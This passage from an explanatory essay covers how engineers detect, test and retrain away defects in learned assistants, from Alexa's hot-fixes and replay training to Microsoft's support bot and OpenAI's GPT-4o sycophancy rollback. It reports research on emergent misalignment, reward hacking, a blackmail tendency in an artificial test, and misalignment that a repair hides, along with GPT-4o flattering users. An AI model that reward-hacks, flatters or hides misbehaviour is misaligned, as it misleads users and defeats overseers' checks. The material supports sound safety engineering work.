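Ahuja and colleagues chose the lower bound to avoid blocking updates unnecessarily. It suits a hot-fix that works as intended. If the policy picks a wrong action with a probability of 0.6 and the hot-fix intercepts exactly that action, eligibility is 0.4 and users never see the error. The lower bound correctly gives a risk of 0. Assuming independence would give 0.24 and assuming the worst case would give 0.4, and either value could block a harmless update.

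The bound is also exact when a hot-fix has stopped applying altogether. Eligibility is then 1, so the bound equals the probability of failure.

The guard-rail underestimates the risk when a hot-fix still applies to some requests, but not to the ones that go wrong. In the lamp example, the hot-fix intercepts only the 40% that the policy would have handled correctly anyway, so the real risk is 0.6, three times the bound of 0.2. With 1,000 lamp requests a week, 600 would go wrong, but the guard-rail would account for only 200, and the update would pass a threshold of 0.25. If failure and eligibility were both 0.5, the program would skip the sample, although up to 500 requests a week could go wrong.

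Engineers could probably avoid this problem by calculating the risk exactly. The formula for expected eligibility already evaluates the hot-fixes separately for each action, so they could add the probabilities of all actions that are both wrong and eligible. For the lamp request, this sum is 0.6. The calculation works as long as the saved sample records everything the hot-fixes depend on.

### Hot-fixes that nobody dares to remove

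Engineers intend hot-fixes to be temporary, but often keep them. Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024) interviewed 18 machine-learning engineers for *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*. One had a model that kept misidentifying the Egyptian president, whose name has many spellings. The engineer added a rule to match similar spellings, because fixing the model would have meant relabelling the training data. Another worked on a support chatbot that made up opening hours, so the team blocked any suggested reply that contained a time. This presumably also blocked some replies with correct times.

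Such filters accumulated. One engineer said that removing them was too risky even after the models had improved, because it might cause failures elsewhere. Engineers can reduce this risk by replaying saved samples with the hot-fix switched off. If the policy passes, they have some evidence that it no longer needs the hot-fix. But a broad hot-fix covers many requests that nobody saved, so a cautious team might first remove it for a small share of users.

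A hot-fix for a language model may be just a sentence in its instructions. In 2026, OpenAI found that its models had developed a habit of mentioning goblins. It removed a reward that favoured such words and filtered the training data, but OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains that GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to its coding assistant, Codex. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that the instruction ruled out mentioning goblins, pigeons "or other animals or creatures unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant". Like Amazon's hot-fixes, the instruction covers far more than the original defect. It is also weaker, because the model may not follow it, whereas a hot-fix in Alexa bypasses the policy.

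These instructions accumulate too. *Governing Technical Debt in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes "prompt cascades", in which teams keep adding lines such as "do not promise refunds" until nobody can safely edit the prompt. In *Configuration, Not Conscience*, Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026) studied 407 system prompts, the standing instructions that a language model gets before a conversation. Thousands of words changed per release where they could compare successive versions, though the exact amounts are uncertain because most of the prompts were leaked or reconstructed. With that much rewriting, a team can easily lose track of which old instructions still have an effect.

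### Keeping saved examples current

Somebody also has to maintain the samples. Ahuja and colleagues rely on experts to decide which ones to add, which is expensive and not always reliable. Anthropic suggests keeping a test case only if two experts would independently agree on whether a result passes. "Turn off the lamp" meets this standard, but "Turn it off" probably doesn't when both the lamp and the music are on. Saving that ambiguous request as a test case could block good updates.

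Even a good sample can become out of date as skills change. If the skill saved as the right action closes down, the progression sample will fail whatever the policy does. If the skill saved as the wrong action closes down, the regression sample will always pass and no longer tests anything. If the music service adds lamp controls, sending it the lamp request may become correct, but the regression sample will still count this as a failure. Engineers can mark such samples as deprecated, but Ahuja and colleagues found them difficult to notice after deploying the system.

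In *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, Song (2026) proposes that once engineers fix a failure in an AI agent, the test case for that failure should permanently join the set that every release must pass. A formal review can update or retire an obsolete case, but nobody may drop a failing one just to get a release through. This makes sense because a team under pressure to release will be most tempted to call a case obsolete when it fails. But the rule won't help find obsolete cases that always pass.

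Regular review dates would help with those. Song requires an expiry date for lessons that an agent carries from one task to the next, and operators could do the same for samples and hot-fixes. When an item reaches that date, operators should review it rather than delete it automatically, since a rare defect can return after a long time. Song bases the method on practical experience rather than experiments, and the paper's one worked example with a language-model agent uses invented numbers.

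### Regression tests for language-model assistants

Engineers were saving failures as tests before today's language-model assistants existed. Ten of the 18 engineers whom Shankar and colleagues interviewed in 2021 and 2022 described adding live failures to their test data. At one company, three people met weekly to review failed predictions, and analysts then collected similar examples.

Recent guidance for language models is similar. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures, about as many as Ahuja and colleagues used. It expects an agent to pass nearly 100% of its regression tests, because they cover tasks the agent could already do. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes automatically rerunning a fixed set of core tasks and past failures after any major change to the model, the prompt templates or the documents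 the assistant draws on. Because a language model can word a correct answer in many ways, the tests check for problems such as new factual errors or weaker refusals, not for identical text.

Randomness is a bigger problem for language-model agents than for Alexa's router. The router gives a probability for every action, so engineers can see a 2% risk of failure after a single run. With an agent, they usually have to run the same case repeatedly and count the failures. Song recommends three to five runs per case and, for safety rules, requires every run to succeed. A failure that happens 2% of the time would still go undetected in five runs about 90% of the time. Requiring every run to succeed can also block good agents. An agent that handles each of 50 cases correctly 99% of the time has only about an 8% chance of passing all of them five times in a row.

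Repeated runs also cost money. *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (2026) points out that the bill grows with the number of cases, the runs per case and the model calls per run, whereas ordinary software tests cost almost nothing to run. This tempts teams to test too little.

In *CASPER*, Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026) argue that one failed case reveals little about a language-model system, while an overall score is too coarse to show what broke. They group similar cases into slices and look for those where performance has fallen. Ahuja and colleagues instead let a single sample block a release. The difference partly reflects what they test. Muse and colleagues worked with agents that repair software, and a new version of such an agent may fail one task by chance and solve another that the old version couldn't. If users have already reported a serious defect, a high probability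 that an update will repeat it is reason enough to hold the update back.

Another way to deal with randomness is to record the model's output and reuse it. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) presents a tool that does this and tests it on six incidents with simulated models. In one, an agent that should have sold about $1,000 of shares sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. The test replays the model's recorded decision and runs the current version of the trading tool on it. For all six incidents, the tests failed on the original code and passed once the code had a safeguard, such as a limit on the value of a trade. The recording tool also partly solves the problem of outdated samples. If the agent goes through a recorded step more or fewer times than before, the test stops with an error, so engineers know they need a new recording.

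But these tests replay the model's recorded decision, so they check the safeguard and not the model. A similar test for Alexa would have missed the lamp failure, in which the hot-fix stayed the same but the policy's output changed. To catch that kind of failure, engineers have to run the new policy itself, as Ahuja and colleagues do.

Chawla and Koul also measured how much a single saved incident can test. They made 192 small changes to the safeguards, one at a time, and their tests caught 51. None of the missed changes would have let the recorded unsafe action through. No test based on the same recordings could have caught 110 of the missed changes, because those changes made no difference to the recorded request. For example, a limit that stops a $190,000 trade might have a fault that appears only at amounts close to the limit.

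Saved voice requests have the same weakness. A policy that passes on "turn off the lamp" may still fail on "switch the lamp off", and an update can break requests that have never failed before. Engineers might anticipate these new failures by saving requests that the old model answered with low confidence. Sheng and Lu found that low confidence predicted fairly well which multiple-choice answers an update would break, but on one set of programming problems it was hardly better than chance.

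## Retraining experiments: teaching the right action and retiring the hot-fix

A hot-fix turns off the lamp, but the policy behind it would still stop the music. Engineers can safely remove the hot-fix only once the policy has learned the right action. Ordinary retraining may not teach it that action, because the reward is unreliable on these requests and the hot-fix keeps most of them from reaching the policy. Ahuja and colleagues therefore add the saved regression and progression samples to the policy's regular training.

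### Replaying saved samples in every batch

Training processes the logged records in batches and adjusts the network's weights after each batch. Amazon used batches of about 32,000 records. For every batch, the training program also draws some saved samples at random and replaces their rewards, giving regression samples (the reported wrong actions) the lowest possible reward and progression samples (the actions users wanted) the highest.

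Training tries to reduce a number called the loss, which for each record is

−*r* × Π(*a* | *x*) / Π₀(*a* | *x*)

This is the weighted reward from off-policy evaluation with its sign reversed. The program averages it separately over the ordinary records (*L*₀) and the saved samples (*L*ₛ), then mixes the two averages:

*L* = (1 − η) × *L*₀ + η × *L*ₛ

The team tried 0.02 and 0.2 for η and chose 0.2. This gives about 33 saved samples 20% of the weight, while 67.5 million ordinary records share the other 80%. Each saved sample counts about as much as half a million ordinary records, even if an expert has labelled it wrongly.

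With so few samples, the network could simply memorise them. To prevent this, the program makes 20 copies of each sample it draws and changes each copy slightly. Inside the network, every candidate action becomes a list of numbers, its *hidden representation*. The program adds random noise to each number in the list:

new value = old value + λ × *c*

Here *c* is a fresh draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and λ sets the strength of the noise. The team tried values of λ from 0 to 3 and chose 2.0. Training ran on 32 processors, each of which added 5 saved samples, with 20 noisy copies of each, to its 1,000 ordinary records. That makes 3,200 noisy copies per batch, or nearly 100 of each saved sample.

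Adding noise trains the policy to choose the right action for any request whose representation is close to that of the saved one. This should include "switch the lamp off" when the saved request is "turn off the lamp". Without noise, the policy did poorly on saved samples held out of training, although Ahuja and colleagues give no figures. But the noise is the same in every direction, so it could also spread the correction towards "turn off the jazz". A progression sample for the jazz request would help prevent that.

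### Why the lowest reward should not be zero

Ahuja and colleagues don't give the value of the "lowest possible reward". Their average rewards of nearly 90% might suggest a scale from 0 to 1, but they normalised their results before publishing. If the lowest reward is zero, the loss on a regression sample is zero whatever the policy does, so the sample can't directly teach the policy to avoid the wrong action.

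One training step shows the problem. The network gives each skill a score, and a skill's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score. For a saved action *a*, the loss pushes the score of skill *j* by

*r* × Π(*a* | *x*) / Π₀(*a* | *x*) × (*I* − Π(*j* | *x*))

where *I* is 1 if *j* is the saved action and 0 otherwise. Suppose that both the old and the new policy respond to "turn off the lamp" by choosing the music service with probability 0.90, home automation with 0.08 and the heating with 0.02. The ratio of the two policies is then 1. The table shows the pushes from one sample and the probabilities after adding them to the scores.

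| Saved sample (invented) | Reward | Push on music, lamp, heating | New probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression: music | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 90.0%, 8.0%, 2.0% |
| Regression: music | −1 | −0.10, +0.08, +0.02 | 88.4%, 9.4%, 2.2% |
| Progression: home automation | 1 | −0.90, +0.92, −0.02 | 62.4%, 34.2%, 3.3% |

A regression sample with a reward of zero changes nothing by itself. The progression sample can still repair the defect, because raising the probability of the right action lowers that of the wrong one. It does so much faster than the regression sample with a reward of −1. But if a user reported only what went wrong, there may be no progression sample, and a zero reward would then leave the defect in place.

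A negative reward alone is also imprecise, because it raises the other skills' probabilities in proportion to their current values. If the heating skill had started at 8% and home automation at 2%, the heating skill would have gained the most.

The same problem occurs elsewhere in machine learning. *Zero Collapse* (2026) notes that attempts with a return of zero contribute nothing to an update that uses raw returns. Subtracting a positive baseline from every return gives those attempts a negative weight. *Learning from eXtreme Bandit Feedback* (Lopez, Dhillon and Jordan, 2020) describes BanditNet, a similar remedy for logged feedback that subtracts a constant from every reward. With a constant of 0.5, rewards of 0 and 1 become −0.5 and +0.5, so regression samples train the model against the wrong action.

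Adding a constant to every reward matters less on ordinary traffic. If the log contains actions in proportion to the logging policy's probabilities, the constant's effects on training cancel out on average. With limited data they may not cancel, and *Offline Contextual Bandits with Overparameterized Models* (2020) describes how a policy trained with only positive rewards can learn to make the logged actions more probable instead of finding the best ones. Saved samples lack this balance because a regression sample always shows the same wrong action, however rarely the policy now takes it.

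The ratio in the loss also affects how long a negative reward keeps affecting training. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) shows that without the ratio, training can keep reducing its loss by making a punished action ever rarer, which eventually ruins the model. In the lamp example, as the music service's probability falls from 90% to 0.9%, the push on it would grow from 0.10 to 0.99 without the ratio but shrink to about 0.01 with it. This matters when the same samples return in every batch. *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion* (2026) studies this kind of reuse, in which the stored feedback stays fixed while the policy learning from it changes.

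Amazon's loss includes the ratio, so a negative reward should be fairly safe there. Methods without the ratio need a more carefully chosen baseline. In *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) analyse language models that learn from old records without the ratio. They prove that shifting the baseline can make the resulting policy more cautious about actions with few records, so the baseline affects what the model learns as well as how noisy the learning is.

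### Results on reported defects

Ahuja and colleagues trained on 75% of about 90 million logged records and 67% of their 50 or so saved samples, and kept the rest for checking and testing. They compared their policy with one that used the same network and logged records but no saved samples. They ran each experiment four times from different random starting weights, and each run took 14 to 16 hours.

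Their main measure, the *remediation percentage*, is the reduction in failing saved samples:

(failures without replay − failures with replay) / failures without replay

The policy averaged 70.0% on the training samples, with 71.42% on regression samples and 66.6% on progression samples. It also passed on the entire hold-out set, which was kept out of training. The team concluded that it could retire about 70% of the corresponding hot-fixes.

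| Measure | Without replay | With replay |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated reward, offline | 89.55% | 89.56% |
| Agreement with the old policy, offline | 98.31% | 98.31% |
| Measured reward, live A/B test | 87.81% | 87.80% (p = 0.4) |

These results are encouraging for a method that makes each batch only 10% larger, and they come from real incidents on a real assistant. But they are based on only 10 to 15 defects, and the claim that the defects went away has different weaknesses from the claim that nothing else changed.

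### How few defects the 70% may cover

The percentages would fit as few as ten failing samples. Five out of seven regression samples is 71.4%, and two out of three progression samples is 66.7%, for a total of seven out of ten. This is an inference from the published figures. Totals of 20 or 30 would also fit, and the exact number is harder to recover because the figures are averages. If the result was seven out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 35% to 93%. This interval assumes that the samples are independent, but several may come from one incident and succeed or fail together.

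The formula also measures net change, so a drop from ten failures to three could mean that training fixed seven samples, or that it fixed eight and broke one that used to pass.

The hold-out set has only about 17 samples, so its perfect result isn't necessarily stronger evidence than the 70% on the training set. Ahuja and colleagues don't say how many of these samples failed without replay. If the proportion was the same as in the ten-failure reading of the training set, about five did. Models don't usually do better on new examples than on those they trained on, but with numbers this small, chance could easily explain it. The team also looked at the hold-out set when testing the noise, so it wasn't entirely new when they reported the final result.

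Each incident appears in both the training set and the hold-out set. For example, the training set might contain "turn off the lamp" and the hold-out set "switch the lamp off". This sensibly tests whether the correction extends to other wordings, which the policy must handle before a hot-fix can be removed, but it can't show whether learning from old incidents prevents new ones. To test that, the team would have had to keep whole incidents out of training.

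Even for old incidents, a retrained model that passes on the saved wordings may still need the hot-fix, which also covers requests that nobody saved. Ahuja and colleagues estimate how many hot-fixes could be removed, but don't report switching them off and measuring the effect. If the hot-fixes stayed on during the live test, they would have hidden any remaining errors on the requests they cover.

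### Did anything else change?

The live test found no significant difference in reward, but a small test can miss a large difference, and the paper doesn't give the number of customers. The p-value still allows a rough estimate of the change in reward. If it comes from an ordinary two-sided test, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.03 to +0.01 percentage points, which rules out a large general decline.

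The live test doesn't rule out a narrow defect, because such a defect hardly changes an average. If the lamp correction spread to a rare request such as "turn off the fan", so that the request turned off the lamp too, the test would almost certainly miss it.

The identical agreement of 98.31% also doesn't show that replay left other requests alone. Each new policy changed 1.69% of the old policy's decisions, but not necessarily the same ones, so the two could disagree with each other on up to 3.4% of requests. Engineers could check this without rewards by comparing the new policies directly and having someone judge whether the changes were good where they differ.

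With replay, both offline measures also varied more between training runs. The spread was small but at least ten times as large as without replay, which suggests that the saved samples made training more sensitive to its random starting point. The release test that replays every saved sample is therefore still necessary after the policy has learned a correction, because another training run might not learn it.

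### Correcting bad examples or deleting them

Amazon's experiment compared replay with doing nothing. It didn't test the simpler idea of finding and deleting the records that taught the policy the wrong action. Later experiments on language models compared deleting such records with adding the right answer, and adding the right answer mostly worked better.

The most careful of them is *Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026). It studies *emergent misalignment*, in which a model that learns one narrow kind of harmful behaviour starts to behave badly on unrelated questions. Epifano trained Qwen2.5-14B, a 14-billion-parameter language model, on 6,849 examples of bad medical advice and the same number of harmless conversations. For other versions, he chose some of the bad examples at random and either deleted them or had another model replace each answer with a correct one. He trained every version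 for the same number of steps, with three random seeds each.

He asked each model 56 open questions, 20 times each, and had a judge model count the misaligned answers. With all the bad examples left in, 28.5% of the coherent answers were misaligned.

| Share of bad examples treated | Misaligned after deletion | Misaligned after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.4% | 24.8% |
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
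| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

The difference at 10% was not statistically significant, but the differences at 25% and 50% were. Correcting a quarter of the examples, rather than deleting them, also raised the quality of answers to new medical questions by 12.9 points out of 100. Correction did better than deletion on a second language model and with bad financial advice too.

Part of this advantage comes from the experiment's design. Deletion made the dataset smaller but the number of training steps stayed the same, so the remaining bad examples were repeated more often. When half of the bad examples were deleted, bad advice appeared about 4,600 times during training, compared with 3,400 times when the same half was corrected.

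Epifano removed this imbalance in another test by deleting a quarter of the bad examples and adding the same number of correct answers to new medical questions. This brought misalignment down to 23.1%, compared with 26.8% for deletion alone and 19.5% for correcting the original examples. The advantage of correcting the originals over adding new answers was significant in the first three runs. Three further runs also favoured correcting the originals, but not significantly. Rewording the bad advice without correcting it didn't help.

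One experiment is closer to a self-learning assistant. Epifano trained a model on examples of *reward hacking*, getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how a task is marked. Deleting a quarter of the examples left the model's hacking score almost unchanged at about 63 out of 100. Replacing them with honest answers lowered it by 21.0 points, just short of the 21.3 he had required in advance, so he counts the result as unresolved.

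A preliminary report, Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, found a similar pattern in Gemini 3 Flash. After training on answers from a larger Gemini model, Flash often doubted that the year was 2026. For 7% of the prompts, an answer mentioned a date. The habit went away when the researchers replaced the answers to those prompts with answers from other models, but hardly changed when they dropped the prompts instead. They saw the same result with a tendency to blackmail people in an artificial test. That tendency depended on prompts that involved role-play.

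But deletion can work if it is nearly complete. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones. A language model picked out 6,000 examples for removal, 5,837 of them risky, and misalignment fell from 18.72% to zero. Epifano's experiments always left at least half of the bad examples in the data.

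Rosser and Lee had much less success with habits that came from broad training data. For most of these habits, except refusing harmful requests, removing the 10% or 25% of documents that seemed most responsible worked no better than removing random ones. Editing the data didn't always help either. When they removed all bold formatting from the training documents, the model used bold in just as many answers as before. They suspect that the model already had such habits and that almost any training as an assistant brought them out.

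For the lamp defect, this suggests that deleting a few misleading records would probably do little. Engineers rarely know which of millions of records led the policy to stop the music, and the policy could still generalise from "turn off the jazz". A progression sample supplies the correct action, which is missing from the log. The comparison is loose because these experiments trained language models on written answers, while Alexa's router learns from rewards. Still, the results are a reason to ask for progression samples with every report.

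### Repairing a model that has already learned the defect

Ahuja and colleagues leave misleading records in the log and add corrections beside them. The closest parallel is Epifano's second set of experiments, which started with models already trained on all the bad medical advice. He then trained each model for another 107 steps on 1,712 examples of one of three kinds.

| Further training | Misaligned answers |
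|---|---|
| None | 28.5% |
| Ordinary conversations | 14.9% |
| Correct answers to other medical questions | 2.5% |
| Correct answers to the original questions | 2.4% |

Further training on any content helped, but correct medical answers helped far more, even when they answered different questions from the ones that had caused the damage. Epifano set a margin of 4.5 points in advance, and the whole confidence interval for the difference between the two medical sets fell within it. Unlike Amazon's p-value of 0.4, this is evidence of equivalence.

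For an assistant, this would mean that correct examples from the same domain might repair a broad fault even if engineers hadn't found every request that caused it. It probably applies less to a narrow fault like the lamp defect. Epifano measured a general tendency to give harmful answers, whereas the policy may handle home automation well in general. The policy needs to learn what "turn off" means when a lamp is mentioned and music is playing.

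The repair was also incomplete. The quality of answers to medical questions stayed 10.5 points below the original model's after training on corrected answers to the original questions, and 12.8 points below after training on the other medical answers. These models learned through a very small set of added weights, which may be easier to repair than a whole network. Epifano didn't test whether the repair would survive further training, which matters for an assistant that retrains every week.

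### Side effects that standard tests miss

Corrections of this kind can change behaviour well beyond their target. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) trained a model to stop refusing requests in one domain, and its refusal rate in another fell from 94% to 64%. Its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 59.7% to 59.4%. They reversed much, but not all, of this kind of damage by adding examples of the behaviour they wanted to keep.

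Multiple-choice tests did not reveal the damage in Epifano's models either. The models' medical exam scores stayed within a point of the original model's, but the judged quality of their written answers varied by more than 50 points.

*Model editing* is meant to avoid side effects by changing only the weights that hold a particular fact or behaviour. The evidence that it does is mixed. *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword* (2025) reports that editing how agents behave in ethical scenarios hardly affected their general knowledge and reasoning. But *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model produced gibberish after repeated edits with ROME, a widely used method. The favourable result comes from standard tests, which may miss the changes that matter most.

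*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to look for changes that nobody thought to test. The original and modified models answer the same prompts, and a language model describes how their answers differ. Another model then sorts new, unlabeled answers by which of the two models wrote them, using only that description. If it does better than chance, the difference is probably real. Each description costs about nine cents to produce and check.

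The researchers used this method on a small Llama model after ten factual edits with ROME, including one about Tirana, the capital of Albania. The edited model tended to drift into the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, even when the prompt was about an entertainer. It was also more willing to justify harm or deception. A test that checked only the model's yes-or-no answers showed almost no change. In another model, trained to forget Harry Potter, answers about other named people and things became slightly worse.

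A similar search could check for side effects of Amazon's replay. People or a language model could look for patterns in the requests that the policies with and without replay handle differently. If "turn off the fan" now turns off the lamp, that request would be one of them. But the search can find only differences that appear on the requests it tests. Pope and colleagues warn that their method may miss rare failures for this reason.

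A repair can also hide a defect instead of removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But when the researchers changed the prompt "Hey I feel bored on a road trip" to mention a fishing trip, 8.7% of the model's answers were misaligned.

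The same happened when they tried to repair a model after the harmful training. They trained it to write insecure code, then trained it on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The model did well on the usual questions but still misbehaved when asked to format its answers like code. Epifano acknowledges that his repaired models might have the same weakness, which he didn't test for.

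Alexa's router is a much smaller and simpler model, so it may not behave this way. But it also learns from context, and a saved sample contains only one context. If the misleading records came mostly from devices with a screen, the repaired policy might turn off the lamp when the request comes from a plain speaker but still stop the music when it comes from a device with a screen. Before removing the hot-fix, engineers could replay the lamp request in each context where the log shows the original failure.

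## Operators' reports: a support bot, a coding agent and the GPT-4o rollback

Microsoft, OpenAI and Cursor, which makes a coding tool, have each described how a learned behaviour went wrong in a live product. Their accounts cover matters that experiments leave out, such as who could have stopped a release and what the company tried first. A hot-fix protects users but can spoil the records used in the next round of retraining. Microsoft's engineers had this problem with their customer-support bot, so they rebuilt it to have hand-written rules limit the policy's options before it chooses, instead of replacing its choice afterwards.

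### How overriding rules corrupt the log

In the bot's original design, hand-written rules took precedence over the learned policy. Sometimes they removed candidates before the policy chose, sometimes they bypassed the policy completely, and sometimes a later component replaced the policy's choice. Karampatziakis and colleagues consider replacement perhaps the worst of the three because it adds errors to the log.

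Suppose the bot's policy chooses among three responses to a question: a support article with probability 0.6, a troubleshooting dialogue with probability 0.3 and a clarifying question with probability 0.1 (the numbers are invented). A rule replaces the article with the dialogue whenever a dialogue exists. The policy chooses the article, but the customer gets the dialogue, which solves the problem.

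If the log stores the policy's choice, the article gets the credit for the dialogue's success. If the log stores the dialogue with the policy's probability of 0.3, the error is harder to see. Customers get the dialogue 90% of the time, because the policy picks it in 30% of cases and the rule substitutes it in another 60%. Inverse propensity weighting divides by the recorded 0.3, so the estimated reward of a policy that always chose the dialogue would be three times too high. The log would also contain no rewards for the article, so retraining could never reveal that the article worked better.

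Engineers could recover the correct figure of 0.9 by running the rule on every choice the policy might have made. This is easy for one rule but much harder in a mature product, which has many rules, some in other teams' components.

### Rules that limit the choice in advance

Microsoft's engineers went through the old rules and kept a few as *business rules*, which the policy may never break. One of the most important is that if a customer asks for a human agent, the bot must comply and do nothing else. Most of the other rules turned out to be assumptions developers had made when they had little data. In the new design, such assumptions can go into the starting policy, where later learning can overturn them.

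The bot now calls the policy on every request, and the policy chooses only among the actions that the business rules allow. If a rule excluded the article in the example, the policy would choose the dialogue with probability 0.75 and the clarifying question with probability 0.25. The log would be correct because the customer would see each one with the probability it records.

Engineers could write the lamp hot-fix this way too, with a rule that removes the music service from the list of candidates whenever someone asks to turn off a lamp. The policy would still handle the request, so the records would stay usable. But the policy wouldn't learn that the music service is wrong, because it could never try that service for this request, and the defect might return as soon as someone removed the rule.

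Business rules also change, so the bot records both the candidate actions they exclude and those they permit. If a new rule would forbid some actions, engineers can use the log to estimate its effect before introducing it. If a new rule would permit more actions, the log has no rewards for them, but engineers can find the affected requests and ask people to judge the risk. Karampatziakis and colleagues also suggest capping the probability of a newly permitted action until a later version of the policy has trained on enough examples of it. The same cap would suit a voice assistant whose music service had just added lamp controls.

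A dashboard for releases shows the estimated results of recently trained policies under several definitions of reward. Operators can let the system automatically release a policy that meets preset conditions, or leave the decision to a person. The team recommends starting with an A/B test of one fixed policy. Engineers should test a policy that updates itself only if the first test goes well, and that policy should train only on its own share of the traffic during the test.

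### What Microsoft's live tests found

Two years later, *Contextual Bandit Applications in a Customer Support Bot* (Sajeev, Huang and colleagues, 2021) reported that problem resolution had risen by over 12% and requests for a human agent had fallen by over 4%. Both changes are relative, so if 40% of customers had said the bot solved their problem, a 12% rise would bring that to about 45%. The two figures come from separate experiments on different parts of the bot.

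| What Microsoft tested | Problem resolution | Requests for a human |
|---|---|---|
| New policy for interpreting customers' questions | +12.45% | −1.12% (not significant) |
| Similar policy, also trained to reduce requests for a human | +4.66% | −2.29% |
| Second policy for recommending help topics, some weeks after release | +2.36% | −4.09% |

The resolution rate covers only customers who answered the survey at the end. In the experiment with the 12.45% gain, that was about 94,000 of 473,000 sessions, or one in five. The team also compared this policy with the bot's original rules, and the rules led to fewer requests for a human. The team thinks this is because the policy more often found no suitable answer and sent customers to an agent. That may be the right outcome for an unusual problem, so fewer requests for a human aren't always an improvement.

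The most useful case for defect correction is the policy that recommended help topics. When someone clicked "Get help" on a Windows settings page, the bot suggested up to six topics before the person typed anything. Editors originally chose these topics by hand. The learned policy updated itself from clicks and survey answers. No test or human approval was required before each update, but an automated monitor raised alerts about unusual behaviour.

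The first version multiplied the estimated chance that a customer would click on a topic by the chance that the customer would then report the problem solved. In an A/B test, it increased both engagement and "assumed success", so Microsoft released it to everyone. A session counts as an assumed success if the customer gets an answer and neither complains nor asks for a human, so the metric includes customers who silently give up.

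After the release, the team kept a small share of customers on the editors' topics as a comparison group. Through this comparison, the team eventually found that the learned policy was doing worse at resolving problems and that its other gains had shrunk. An A/B test before release couldn't have shown this because the policy kept changing afterward.

The engineers responded by changing how the policy combined the two estimates:

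score = (chance of a click)^λ × (chance of a solution)^(1 − λ)

They made λ smaller on pages with enough survey answers, so that clicks counted for less there. Suppose one topic has a 30% chance of a click and a 40% chance of then solving the problem, while another has 15% and 70%. Multiplying the two probabilities gives scores of 0.12 and 0.105, so the first topic ranks higher. With λ = 0.2, the scores are about 0.38 and 0.51, so the second, more helpful topic ranks higher.

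The second version replaced the first and, measured against a new comparison group, improved over several weeks instead of getting worse. The team doesn't report how far resolution fell under the first version or how long the fall took to appear. The first version apparently stayed live until the second was ready.

A comparison group like this would also work for Alexa's weekly updates. It would show a slow decline in the average, but not a defect that affects only lamp requests.

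### Training changes that passed separately and failed together

In April 2025, GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, and OpenAI updated it every few months. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that each update combined many small training changes that engineers had tested individually. The April update included changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

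OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. It believes the April changes together weakened its main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. User ratings probably made this worse, since users sometimes prefer replies that agree with them, as the experiments with simulated users also suggested.

Two changes that are harmless separately can do harm together. In an invented example, an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. Each change moves a tenth of the total weight from the main reward to the ratings.

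| Weight of main reward and ratings (invented) | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update: 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| With either change alone: 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| With both changes: 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

An engineer who tested each change alone would see that honesty still won both times. They would notice the warning sign, a narrower margin, only if they measured it.

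### Favourable tests and uneasy testers

The combined update did well in OpenAI's offline tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this defect. It measured ratings, preferences between pairs of replies and how much people used ChatGPT. OpenAI had trained the update on ratings, so a model that had learned to please users at the expense of honesty would probably be rated well. OpenAI had no release test for flattery, although its Model Spec, the published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that it was concerning that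 the company had deployed a model whose goals so clearly differed from the intended ones.

In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) of The New York Times later gave a more detailed account, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. They report that engineers built many candidate versions and tested a handful on users. Users preferred the replies of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH flattered people and pushed too hard to keep conversations going.

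The two accounts differ about sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement). OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag it, and that some were more worried about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the tone team had set up a channel on Slack, the company's messaging system, to discuss it. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became part of the formal review. In that case, OpenAI's main problem was that the people who noticed the defect couldn't block the release.

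### Five days from release to rollback

OpenAI's account and news reports from the time give this sequence:

- **Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April:** OpenAI releases the update, reaching all users by Friday.
- **Saturday and Sunday:** Staff monitor early use while people post examples of absurd praise. On Sunday, chief executive Sam Altman calls recent versions "too sycophant-y and annoying", as CTV News reported. Late that night, OpenAI changes the system prompt to reduce the flattery.
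- **Monday 28 April:** OpenAI starts restoring the previous version. This takes about 24 hours, because the company wants to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.
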